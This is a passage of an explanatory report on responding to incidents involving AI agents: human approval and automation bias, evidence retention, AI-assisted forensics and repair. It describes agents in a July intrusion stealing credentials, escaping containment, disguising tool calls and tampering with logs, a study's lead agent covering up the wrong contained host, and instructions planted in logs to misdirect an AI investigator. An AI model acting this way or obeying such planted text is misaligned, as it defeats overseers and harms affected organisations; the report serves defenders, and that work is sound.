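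The rule also applies outside hacking tests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring is compulsory for evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has tools. For Astra, a stronger model, monitoring is compulsory for every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

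The two half-hours are not the whole delay:

worst-case delay = time to detect + 30 minutes + 30 minutes + time to stop

OpenAI gives no figures for detection or stopping time. If detection takes 5 minutes and stopping takes 10, the total is 75 minutes, enough for about 400 actions at the rate of Hugging Face's busiest day. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute contained its July incident roughly an hour after detecting it, so an hour or so is realistic for a prepared team.

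If nobody answers a page, there is no limit on how long the agents can keep acting. A page unread from midnight to eight allows eight hours of activity. Once the automatic termination works, a ten-minute limit on answering would cut the total in this example to 55 minutes (5 + 30 + 10 + 10). The agents would then stop sooner when nobody answers than when a responder answers and hesitates. This seems right, because a responder who answers can at least investigate.

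The rule suits intrusions that develop over hours, such as the one in OpenAI's chronology of 11 July. Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face production system at 04:38, posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board at 05:04, and first ran their own commands on a production machine at 16:07. If the first alert had come with that extraction, a 75-minute response would have stopped the agents at 05:53. That is 49 minutes too late to keep the credentials off the board, but more than ten hours before the agents ran commands. Single irreversible acts, such as reading a secret or deleting a database, need to be blocked in advance.

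The word "conclusively" matters as much as the timing, because it means a responder who is unsure must pause. The word will help only if OpenAI counts an alert as false because the agent stayed within its limits, not just because someone traced the alert to a test, as happened on 27 June.

### Do people merely approve?

A rule like OpenAI's depends on responders using their 30 minutes to think. Many engineers doubt that they will. In his conference slides, *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko asserts that human review fails because "people rubber-stamp AI suggestions", but he cites no study.

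Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people to supervise work they no longer practise, so they are less able to step in when the automation fails. Later researchers used the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into following wrong advice and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A related problem is *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to approval requests as they pile up.

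*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an AI agent. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group reviewed only the actions that an AI reviewer had not already allowed. The third set rules beforehand for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

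| | Approve everything (34 people) | AI reviews first (44) | Rules beforehand (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The first group accepted 94 per cent of the necessary actions and 40 per cent of the unrequested ones, so they were clearly telling the two apart and not merely approving. They still accepted two in five of the actions they should have questioned, although the study was short and no real money was at stake.

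The third group did worst, which weakens the case for advance limits as a solution. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, postponing most of their decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two of the seven unrequested actions and none of the necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 members chose it. Yan can't say why this group approved more often. The requests it saw covered only the kinds of action its members had marked "ask", and Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone, so the comparison isn't fully random.

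The results for coding agents are much worse. In an Anthropic test that Hyrax summarises, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while Anthropic's automatic check caught 937 (89 per cent). People blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because people missed about five in six even early on. They may not have understood what the commands would do. Anthropic also sells the automatic check, which did far worse in the independent stress test described earlier.

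Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99 per cent of requests if 99 in 100 were harmless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, according to Hyrax, so they evidently don't approve everything, though plans may be easier to judge than commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched approvals off, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files.

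People are also poor judges of their own attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 faults. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A responder's confidence that an alert is false is therefore only weak evidence that it is.

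Experts doing their own work seem less suggestible. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches (about 7 per cent of all assessments) were wrong. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it made their errors larger. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so when its advice was wrong, experts followed it more than 7 per cent of the time.

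*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed earlier experiments and found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. The four without it all used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine with it used paid online workers who had no stake in the answer.

People reviewing requests can tell good ones from bad, but they miss many bad ones, especially when the request is technical or comes late in a long session.

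None of these experiments involved security analysts during an incident. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security staff ranked overreliance on AI above its tendency to make things up, and the study proposes testing senior and junior analysts under time pressure. Falowo and Bou Abdo (2025), in *Empirical Study on Automation, AI Trust, and Framework Readiness*, asked 194 US professionals yes-or-no questions about automated response, but the answers describe attitudes, not what people do during an incident. Until someone tests analysts under time pressure, a security team can learn more from its own drills than from these studies.

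### What improved people's decisions

Feedback probably helps people fix hidden faults. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 27.8 to 51.4 per cent. Every participant got the feedback, so practice may account for some of the rise. A recent obvious failure also helped, but the effect seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. Those 11 came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

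Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault (10.8 minutes on average) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes). Those who rated their Python skills more highly fixed more of the hidden faults, but those with more experience of using agents did not. A team choosing who should judge a payment incident should therefore prefer someone who knows payments to someone who is experienced with agents.

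People check more when checking is easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. OpenAI's rule makes use of this tendency by making it easier to pause a run than to let it continue. Explanations are less dependable, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that they can increase overreliance but reduce it when the reader can easily verify the answer. It also cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they make their own decision before seeing it, as the pathologists did.

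A second opinion should start from the evidence, not from the first opinion. The best support for this comes from AI systems that sort security alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports a design that cut missed attacks from 40.4 to 3.1 per cent by having a separate reasoning process judge each conclusion and require stronger evidence to close an alert. Review within the original process could introduce new errors. Human review probably has the same weakness when a colleague hears "it's just the nightly test" before opening the log.

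*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that managers rotate people between tasks and keep approval decisions away from anyone who stands to benefit from them. A sales manager, for example, shouldn't decide whether to halt sales. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds that managers should count supervision as work and allow time for it. It also suggests showing people the effects of an action before they approve it. That is sensible, but the idea that it leads to better decisions is still a hypothesis.

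### A sample decision screen

Suppose the wholesaler's payment service takes customers' card payments and issues refunds. At 02:18 on a Saturday, software revokes the refund agents' credential because of suspicious refunds, but the refunds continue. Two minutes later the people with authority over the service receive this screen:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Isolate the payment service from the network? |
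| Known facts, from the service's log and the bank | Since 02:06, three $80 refunds a minute have gone to one card with no matching orders. They now come from an administrator account created at 02:04 |
| Unknown | Who or what controls that account, and whether it has read 30,000 customers' card details |
| Agent's account, unconfirmed | The refund coordinator reports that it is clearing a backlog. The complaints database contains none for this card |
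| Option A: isolate the service | Stops the refunds and any transfer of card details. Customers cannot pay. Takes 2 minutes; 10 minutes to undo |
| Option B: disable the new account | Customers can still pay. Fails if there is another hidden account |
| Option C: keep running and investigate | Preserves sales but stops nothing |
| Cost of waiting | $240 a minute in refunds, and a possible loss of about $500,000 if card details leave |
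| Cost of isolating | $50 a minute in lost orders until 06:00, then $700 a minute |
| Who decides | Operations manager; from 02:25, the finance director or the on-call analyst |
| Deadline and default | 02:30. If nobody has answered, software isolates the service, keeps calling, and demands a review by 05:30 |

People tend to accept confident-sounding advice whether or not it is right, according to research cited in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), so the screen keeps the agent's account apart from the known facts and gives it no more prominence than its evidence deserves. The screen shows no recommended option, so the manager has to form a view. Each fact should link to the log entry that supports it.

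Isolating the service from 02:20 until 06:00 would cost $11,000. Compared with option B, this is worth paying if the chance that B fails and the card details leak is more than about 2 per cent (11,000 / 511,000). Nobody can estimate that chance precisely at 02:20, but an unexplained administrator account makes a figure below 2 per cent hard to defend. In the middle of the day isolation would cost $42,000 an hour, so the managers might reasonably choose option B as the default.

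During the ten minutes allowed for a person to answer, up to $2,400 in refunds can go out and the card details stay exposed. But the operations manager can use that time to point out, for instance, that a contractor is testing refunds tonight. If the managers think the wait is too risky, they can shorten the deadline.

### Whether the default takes the decision away

If the person on call sleeps through the deadline and software isolates the service, leaving customers unable to pay, it is fair to ask whether a human decided anything. Calling this human oversight might look like a way to blame a manager for what a machine did.

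The usual argument for letting software act by default when nobody answers is that people chose the default in advance and can reverse it. I think this is mostly right, because some default is unavoidable. If nobody answers and the software does nothing, the service keeps running, and that outcome also follows from a choice somebody made or neglected to make. People have more influence if they choose the default before an incident, with its downsides written down, than if they discover it afterwards.

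But the reply depends on facts that an organisation can check. Somebody must have considered the default, and Yan's experiment suggests that people can write rules without deciding much. All three of Yan's groups also reported high control, including the one that blocked the fewest unrequested actions, so a manager's feeling of being in charge is weak evidence of actual control. Reversal must also work in practice. The wholesaler can reconnect its service in ten minutes, but it can't recover the orders it lost. If the default has taken effect 30 times in three months without anyone reviewing it, the managers have stopped overseeing it, even if they signed off on it.

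### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon ask some organisations to show that their oversight works. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
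- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

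Article 14 sets no response time and does not require a person to approve every action. A default pause is compatible with it, as long as the people in charge understand the pause and can override it. An approval request that expires in one minute would be harder to defend.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The wholesaler's invoice agent is probably outside the list, but an agent that ranks the wholesaler's job applicants would probably be on it. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, so the article would probably not have applied to OpenAI's evaluation in July.

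These duties were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to The National Law Review.

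## Investigating with logs and AI tools

Once responders have stopped an agent, they need to find out what it did, on whose instructions, and whether it is likely to do it again. METR also wants investigators to ask whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether their training had reinforced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that answering all these questions could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner. Most companies need only the narrower investigation, but even that depends on records they started keeping before the incident.

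### The evidence to keep

Suppose 1,140 products vanish from the food wholesaler's catalogue one April afternoon. The database log records that the buying manager's account deleted them, but she says she deleted nothing. Her colleagues would want the following evidence:

| Evidence | Question it answers | How companies lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | What did the agent see and do, and in what order? | The vendor deletes it after a fixed period |
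| Prompts, documents read and memory, as they stood at the time | What was the agent told, and by whom? | Somebody edits the prompt, or the agent overwrites its memory the next night |
| Tool calls, including rejected ones | What did the agent try before it succeeded? | The harness records only the calls that ran |
| Versions and settings of the model and harness | Did an update change the agent's behaviour? | The provider updates the model without changing its name |
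| Credentials used, and who issued them | Under whose authority did the agent act, and what else could it reach? | Several agents share one account |
| Receiving systems' logs | What actually changed? | The default retention period is short |

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has a similar list, which includes an agent's prompts, its tool calls and changes to its memory.

Rejected calls are easy to overlook because nothing happened as a result. But if a server refused an agent three times and the agent then got in through another account, the refusals are the best evidence that it was working around a restriction.

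The trajectory can mislead investigators. In roughly 7 per cent of the July transcripts that METR evaluated, agents disguised some of their tool calls so that they appeared to run a different command from the one they actually ran. All the cases METR saw were small in scale. The host's records and the receiving system's log would help to reveal differences between the apparent and actual commands.

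The wholesaler's harness vendor keeps trajectories for only 30 days. TechRadar lists three cases in which 30 days would have been too short. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach involving its Gemini model. Six months would be a safer minimum for any agent that can affect outsiders.

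### Key Practice 5

The fifth Key Practice from NIST, NSA and CISA covers the collection, retention and analysis of evidence. As The National Law Review summarises it, operators should:

- preserve model weights, intermediate checkpoints, environments, sandbox and network logs, and rejected actions, to the extent necessary to investigate
- keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs from which they can reconstruct trajectories, tool calls and reasoning
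- have people verify key facts, and have models from outside the originating model's family cross-check them
- find out whether similar agents were involved or had the same failure of controls

An operator can follow the first item only if it has the model. The wholesaler rents its models, so it can only record the exact version and ask the provider to keep that version available. "To the extent necessary" is also hard to apply on the first day, when nobody knows what will be necessary. I would keep everything connected with the affected agents until the investigation ends, then delete what it didn't use.

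Some of that material will be personal data, such as customers' emails that an agent has read. That summary, written by lawyers, advises companies to reconcile such preservation with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident. It also notes that the agencies don't address legal privilege, which can keep some investigation documents out of a lawsuit.

### Tracing a deletion through two delegations

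The manager's account is a starting point, but it doesn't prove that she deleted the products. Many office agents act through the account of the person they are helping, and the database then records only that person. Investigators can work backwards:

1. **Database log.** At 14:32:07 the manager's account deleted 1,140 products, using a session with its own number.
2. **Login system.** That session came from the server that runs the company's agents, under a token the manager had granted to her office assistant that morning. Her laptop had a different session.
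3. **Harness records.** At 14:32:05 a catalogue agent on that server sent a deletion request listing the same 1,140 product numbers.
4. **Catalogue agent's trajectory.** At 14:31:40 it had received a message from the office assistant: remove every product that nobody has ordered for 90 days.
5. **Office assistant's trajectory.** At 14:30:55 the manager had asked it to remove the discontinued cheeses, of which there were 12.

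The manager delegated to the assistant, and the assistant delegated to the catalogue agent. The error arose in the second delegation, when the assistant expanded the manager's request about 12 cheeses to cover every product without a recent order, including the Christmas puddings. The catalogue agent followed its instructions, so retraining or replacing it would not fix the problem.

The third step is the weakest. If that server sends 30 database requests a minute and the two clocks may differ by five seconds either way, about five requests will fit the time of the deletion. In this case investigators can identify the right one by its product numbers. When requests look alike, they need a reference number that the harness attaches to the manager's original request and that every later agent and system copies into its own log. The log should also name the agent that acted and the person whose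 authority it used.

A large incident may have too many chains of assignments to follow one by one. In July, one agent handed out hundreds of assignments on the message board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. METR randomly sampled 30 agent runs and found that nine had received work that originated with this agent. The true share is plausibly between 15 and 50 per cent, which is imprecise but enough to establish that this agent mattered to the incident.

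### What reruns can show

Giving the assistant the same request one more time proves little, because the model's output varies from run to run. The provider may also have updated the model, and the catalogue and the agents' memories have changed since April.

Several hundred reruns can be more useful. Suppose investigators copy both agents and the April catalogue to an isolated system and repeat the manager's request 200 times. The assistant broadens it in 12 runs, or 6 per cent. They then instruct the assistant to pass on the user's exact wording, and it broadens the request in one of 200 more runs. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, so the instruction probably helps. With 20 runs of each version, they would have expected about one failure without the instruction and none with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

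Investigators can also repeat a single step, which takes much less computing. They restore the recorded conversation to a chosen point, have the model write the next message 100 times, and then do the same from an earlier point. If the assistant broadens the request 40 times in 100 after reading a report on slow-selling stock, but only twice in 100 before reading it, the report probably prompted the error.

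If the mistake never recurs in 200 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. An assistant that handles one such request a day could then make the mistake five times a year. Even with more reruns, investigators would learn only what the agent tends to do in those conditions, so they need the April records to establish what it did in April.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt the intrusion

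Hugging Face's investigators recovered 17,613 of the intruding agents' actions. One person reading an action a minute would have needed about 293 hours, or seven working weeks, to review them all, so the company ran AI analysis agents over the log instead. According to Hugging Face, the analysis agents reconstructed the timeline, extracted traces that defenders could search for elsewhere, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, the visual replay that Hugging Face published afterwards, groups the actions into about 6,280 clusters and nine phases.

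The company says this took hours when it would usually have taken days, but that is its own estimate and doesn't measure accuracy. According to a passage quoted by Schneier, Hugging Face took the records from the agents' logs on a code sandbox they had used, so the timeline covers only what the company could recover.

Hugging Face first tried to do the analysis with leading commercial models hosted by their providers. This failed because the requests contained large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked them. Such requests look much the same whether the sender is planning an attack or investigating one, so the blocking was predictable and the precaution reasonable. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

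The company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where no outside provider can block a request. Running GLM-5.2 in-house also kept the attack data, including stolen credentials, inside the company.

### Arranging a model beforehand

Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. This is good advice, but it is harder to follow for a company that doesn't host AI models, such as a food wholesaler. One reader commented under the disclosure that four Nvidia Spark machines, which are small desktop computers, would run GLM-5.2 well enough for forensic work, but nobody there tested this. A smaller company could rent suitable machines in its own cloud account, or sign a contract that requires an incident response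 firm to supply a model.

Whoever supplies it should test it on the kind of material it will have to read. The wholesaler could take an old attack log, or have a security firm make one, and plant 20 facts in it, such as a stolen key used at 03:12. The test would measure four things:

- whether the model refuses any part of the log
- how many of the 20 facts it finds, and how many it invents
- how long it takes
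- whether it accounts for every record

The last of these matters because a model may skip a passage with no indication that it has done so. If a model is given 17,613 records to group and its groups contain only 17,200, someone should look at the missing 413.

If the company prefers a commercial model, it should run the same test on that model and ask the provider whether it offers less restricted access to verified defenders. Approval may take longer than an incident lasts, so the company should apply before one occurs. The self-hosted model is still worth keeping as a fallback.

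### How well AI investigates

Early results were poor. OpenRCA, a benchmark for finding the causes of software failures, contains 335 real cases from three enterprise systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of monitoring data. Budichenko reports that the best system at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a specially built agent, solved 38 of the cases (11.34 per cent). The models' answers sounded confident whether they were right or wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so its score doesn't show what current models can do.

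Evidence from 2026 is more encouraging, though mixed. The redesigned alert-sorting system described in the previous section missed only 3.1 per cent of attacks. But METR had to delegate much of its July investigation to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". Its software was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR merged the two categories. The human investigators also made mistakes. They first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of the agents' project, and learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

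Teams of agents have further weaknesses. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including legal work, sales and security incidents. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation, had its own documents, tools and credentials in an isolated container, and could reach the others only by message. The researchers varied the scenario, message system, harness and model one at a time, using current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. They then compared the agents' claims with the containers' records.

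They found 20 kinds of failure, and several would damage an investigation:

- Agents often contacted a colleague only when the task mentioned what that colleague held. Otherwise they might report a document as "not provided" when another agent on the list had it.
- No agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they took statements about files, systems and websites on trust.
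- Lead agents filed their reports before colleagues had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.
- The overall score for a task could be high even when agents had misled one another or failed to cooperate.

The second finding matters most for incident response. In one run, an agent that could reach the web concluded that it couldn't, because its usual tool had refused two requests. It told its colleague that it had no web access, and the team failed a task it could have completed. When an AI investigator reports no sign of data theft, a person should therefore ask which logs it tried to search and whether it could open them.

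### The wrong host stays contained

In the study's incident INC-2208, a team of agents responded to an intrusion. The analyst agent had a record tracing the malicious program to a machine called vpn-gw-2. The lead agent told it that the team had contained vpn-gw-1. The analyst objected, explained why its record pointed to vpn-gw-2, and asked the lead to contain that machine. The lead refused. In its final report, the analyst named vpn-gw-2 in the text but entered vpn-gw-1 in the field for the contained host. The run still scored 0.71 out of 1.

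The lead had private instructions to cover up the truth, so the case doesn't show how often an honest team would make this mistake. Finding the right answer wasn't enough here because the analyst had no authority to act on its evidence and the process didn't require anyone to resolve the conflict. A company that lets agents respond to incidents could have software compare the host named in the evidence with the host that was contained, and page a person if they differ. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents' factual claims were checked only where the process required it.

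The study has limits as a guide to practice. AI agents did much of the labelling, and people verified the most important results. The researchers claim that these failures occur but don't say how often. Each harness ran with models that suited it, so they also can't fully separate the harness's influence from the model's. Gaps in the records caused errors too, because an automatic check could flag an action as invented when the agent had taken it but nobody had logged it. Investigators at a company could make the same mistake about an agent or an employee.

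### Text that misdirects an AI reader

Logs contain text that outsiders wrote, such as usernames, file names and web addresses. Budichenko describes how an attacker could get a program to log a malicious instruction, which an AI agent then reads during the investigation and obeys, perhaps by leaking passwords. A subtler attack would only have to mislead the agent. A username such as "scheduled security test, ignore until 04:00" might be enough to make a model classify the entries that follow as harmless.

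Agents can also leave such text without meaning to mislead an investigator. The messages METR studied in July were addressed to other agents, and some used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to direct those agents' work. An AI tool reading these messages has to treat them as evidence and not follow them as orders.

An AI investigator should therefore only read copies of the logs and write a report, with no other tools, no working credentials and no internet access. An instruction planted in the logs can then corrupt only the report. To detect this, the company can give a second model the same records with the free-text fields removed, leaving times, accounts, addresses and amounts. If the second model flags entries that the first marked as harmless, a person should read them.

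### Dividing the work and counting the cost

AI is best used for sorting records, grouping them and proposing explanations. Budichenko would trust it with much the same work, but not with final decisions or unapproved risky actions. Open Security Architecture, which publishes reusable security designs, adds in a draft pattern that the tool should cite its evidence and offer alternatives, and that analysts need a plan for when it is unavailable or plainly wrong.

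People should check any facts that someone will act on: how the agent got in, which credentials it touched, what data left, whose agent it was and whether it is still active. They need to open the original record each time, because a model can misquote the log it cites.

The second model should come from a different model family, since related models are likely to miss the same things. Key Practice 5 calls for a family other than that of the agent under investigation. Hugging Face met this condition by luck, because it did not yet know that the intruders ran on OpenAI's models when it chose GLM-5.2. The second model should draft its own timeline before it sees the first model's timeline.

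For an incident the size of Hugging Face's, the human part might look like this:

| Check | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Key facts against original records | 40 facts, 10 minutes each | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Disagreements between the two models | 15, at 20 minutes each | 5 hours |
| Random sample of groups that both models called harmless | 150 groups, 2 minutes each | 5 hours |

That comes to 16 hours and 40 minutes, or about five and a half hours for a team of three, compared with 293 hours to read everything. These figures are guesses, and a team should replace them with times from its own drills.

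Even if the sample of 150 groups contains no mistakes, the true error rate could be 2 per cent, so as many as 110 of the 5,500 groups marked harmless could be wrong. One of those might record a stolen key. The team can reduce that risk by searching the raw logs for the name of every important credential, which takes minutes and does not rely on either model's judgement. Checking the logs cannot reveal actions that nobody logged.

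In the first hour, the team should confirm the list of credentials that the agents copied and pass it to whoever can revoke them, because the credentials may still work. The team can then investigate why the agents copied them, which can take a few weeks.

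## Repairing systems and restarting agents

By the time investigators know what an agent did, people and other programs may have been working from its output for days. Replacing the agent doesn't correct any of that work. Responders also have to repair what the agent changed, deal with actions they can't reverse, and bring the agent back slowly enough to notice if the repair has failed.

### What needs repair besides the agent

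| What may be wrong | Repair | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Changed data | Restore the affected records from a copy older than the first bad change | Compare the records with the copy |
| Credentials the agent created, copied or read | Revoke and replace them | Try the old ones; every service should refuse them |
| Code and settings | Reinstall a verified version | Compare the running files with the verified ones |
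| Scheduled jobs and queued work | Remove or hold whatever the agent added | Read the queue before releasing it |
| Stored memories | Remove the bad entry and anything agents derived from it | Give a test copy the tasks that used to go wrong |
| Other agents' work | Redo it from corrected inputs | Compare the old and new results |

Restoring a whole database is quick but can do new damage. If the food wholesaler restores Sunday's backup on Wednesday, it loses three days of genuine orders. It is safer to load the backup beside the live database and copy back only the affected records. Monday night's backup may already contain the error, so investigators have to find out when the first bad change happened before choosing a backup.

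Responders also need to check stored copies of software. OpenAI found that its agents had replaced a trusted software image in the package service's cache with their own version. It found no evidence that any workload had run the altered copy, but one could have done so later. Signing-key material had also been left behind, and agents reused it on 19 July. OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised and began a full rebuild of the affected cluster, its database and its storage. A rebuild takes longer than removing known traces, but it can also remove those that nobody has found.

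### Undoing and compensating

Undoing an action returns a system to its previous state, as when an engineer restores a deleted folder. Some actions can't be undone, so responders can only compensate with a new action that offsets the harm.

Suppose the invoice agent has paid twelve $5,000 invoices twice. Five of the duplicate payments are still pending, so the bank can cancel them. The other seven, totaling $35,000, have reached the suppliers. The wholesaler can ask for the money back or deduct it from the suppliers' next invoices, but it may lose $5,000 if one of them has closed.

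Messages are harder to put right because the recipients may have acted on them. If an agent wrongly tells 200 customers that a cheese contains nuts, the company can send them a correction, but some will have thrown the cheese away. The company then has to ask which customers did so and reimburse them. Leaks are harder still to put right because the company can't replace some information, such as a customer's home address, the way it can replace a password.

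Compensation can also cause new errors. If a clerk deducts $5,000 from a supplier's next invoice and the supplier also returns the money, it ends up $5,000 short. One person should therefore keep the list of compensating actions, each with the reference number of the original payment or message. People should approve these actions, because they affect outsiders who have already suffered one mistake.

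### A false supplier record and what came from it

On Monday, an agent reads an email from Hillside Dairy about closing for a public holiday and records that the dairy is closing for good. Other agents use the record, and by Wednesday the wholesaler has two unnecessary orders:

| Item | Recorded origin | Names Hillside? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier record, version 7 | Monday's email | Yes | Restore version 6 |
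| Weekly supply summary | 40 supplier records, including this one | Yes | Rewrite from the corrected records |
| Cheddar forecast | The summary and past sales | No | Recalculate from the new summary |
| Order for 300 cases, not yet dispatched | The forecast | No | Cancel |
| Order for 100 cases, already delivered | The forecast | No | Return, resell or keep |

A buyer corrects the false record, but the forecast still predicts a shortage, so the purchasing agent will order more cheddar on Thursday. Searching for "Hillside" would not reveal the problem, because the forecast and the orders contain only products and quantities.

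The search is much easier if, whenever an agent writes something, the harness records the identity and version of everything the agent read to produce it. Responders can then start from version 7 of the supplier record and follow the links forward. If the wholesaler has placed 90 orders since Monday, responders need to recheck only two. They should pause the agents involved and make the repairs in the order shown in the table. If they corrected the forecast first, its next update would bring back the error from the old summary.

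A link shows only that an item may be wrong. The bread forecast also drew on the summary, but recalculating it would probably give the same result. Links become useless if an agent reads its whole memory before every task, because everything it writes then appears to depend on everything it has stored. Links also don't record what people did after reading the summary. If a manager read it and telephoned another dairy, the harness has no record of the call, so the company should alert everyone who received the summary.

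Memories are especially easy to miss. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 683 papers on agents that update their own memories, skills, procedures or model weights as they work. It uses the term "reusable influence" for a stored item's power to affect later behaviour, and notes that this influence can grow as agents transform the item. Suppose the purchasing agent responded to the forecast by saving a rule to order cheddar two weeks early. The rule turns a mistaken fact about one dairy into a standing instruction about every cheddar supplier. Deleting the fact leaves the rule in force, and it may have no visible effect until the next cheddar order.

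Chen and colleagues also argue that it is harder to show that a recovery worked than to show that an attack works. One success is enough to demonstrate an attack, but a recovery has to cover every place where the bad item could take effect again. They found little evidence on repairing derived items, or on whether a fault returns once an agent resumes learning. Recording origins is sensible engineering, but nobody has shown how reliably it leads to a full repair. The wholesaler could test its own repair by running repaired copies of the agents through a simulated month of orders, with their memories updating as usual, and checking whether they still buy too much cheddar. Rules that an agent writes after an incident, as in AIR, also need recorded origins, in case a rule is wrong.

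### Key Practice 7

The seventh Key Practice from NIST, NSA and CISA covers what operators should do before they restart an agent. According to The National Law Review, they should:

- rebuild from verified versions of the model weights, harness code, software images and tool settings
- patch or report any weakness that the agent exploited
- confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and stop mechanisms work
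- check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the trajectory
- document the decision to restart and the remaining risk, and write an after-action report

A patch helps only if it reaches the software that is running. OpenAI's later security tests found a flaw in Brotli, a common data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version at the time, so companies using the released version still had the flaw.

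Operators can replay an incident in several ways. They can run the new monitor on the old trajectory to see which action triggers an alert. They can send the agent's old requests to an isolated copy of the rebuilt system, which should refuse them. They can also rerun the agent on the same task many times, because its behaviour varies between runs.

OpenAI used two of these methods after July. It ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky tool calls, on some of the runs from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It also built a test of how often models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the harness and instructions from its commercial coding product cut the rate of such attacks more than a hundredfold. If the rate had been 10 per cent, for example, a hundredfold cut would still leave about 20 attacks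 in 20,000 runs.

A replay tests only the route that the agent took last time. OpenAI's repair in early July would probably have passed a replay, but agents soon got out by another route. Operators therefore also need human or AI testers to look for new routes.

The record of remaining risk can be short. The wholesaler might write: "The invoice agent may still misread scanned invoices. Our tests can't rule out an error rate of 1 per cent. We have capped payments at $500. The finance director accepts this risk until 30 November." Like a pre-authorised response, the entry needs an expiry date and the signature of someone with the authority to accept the loss.

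### Incidents during model training

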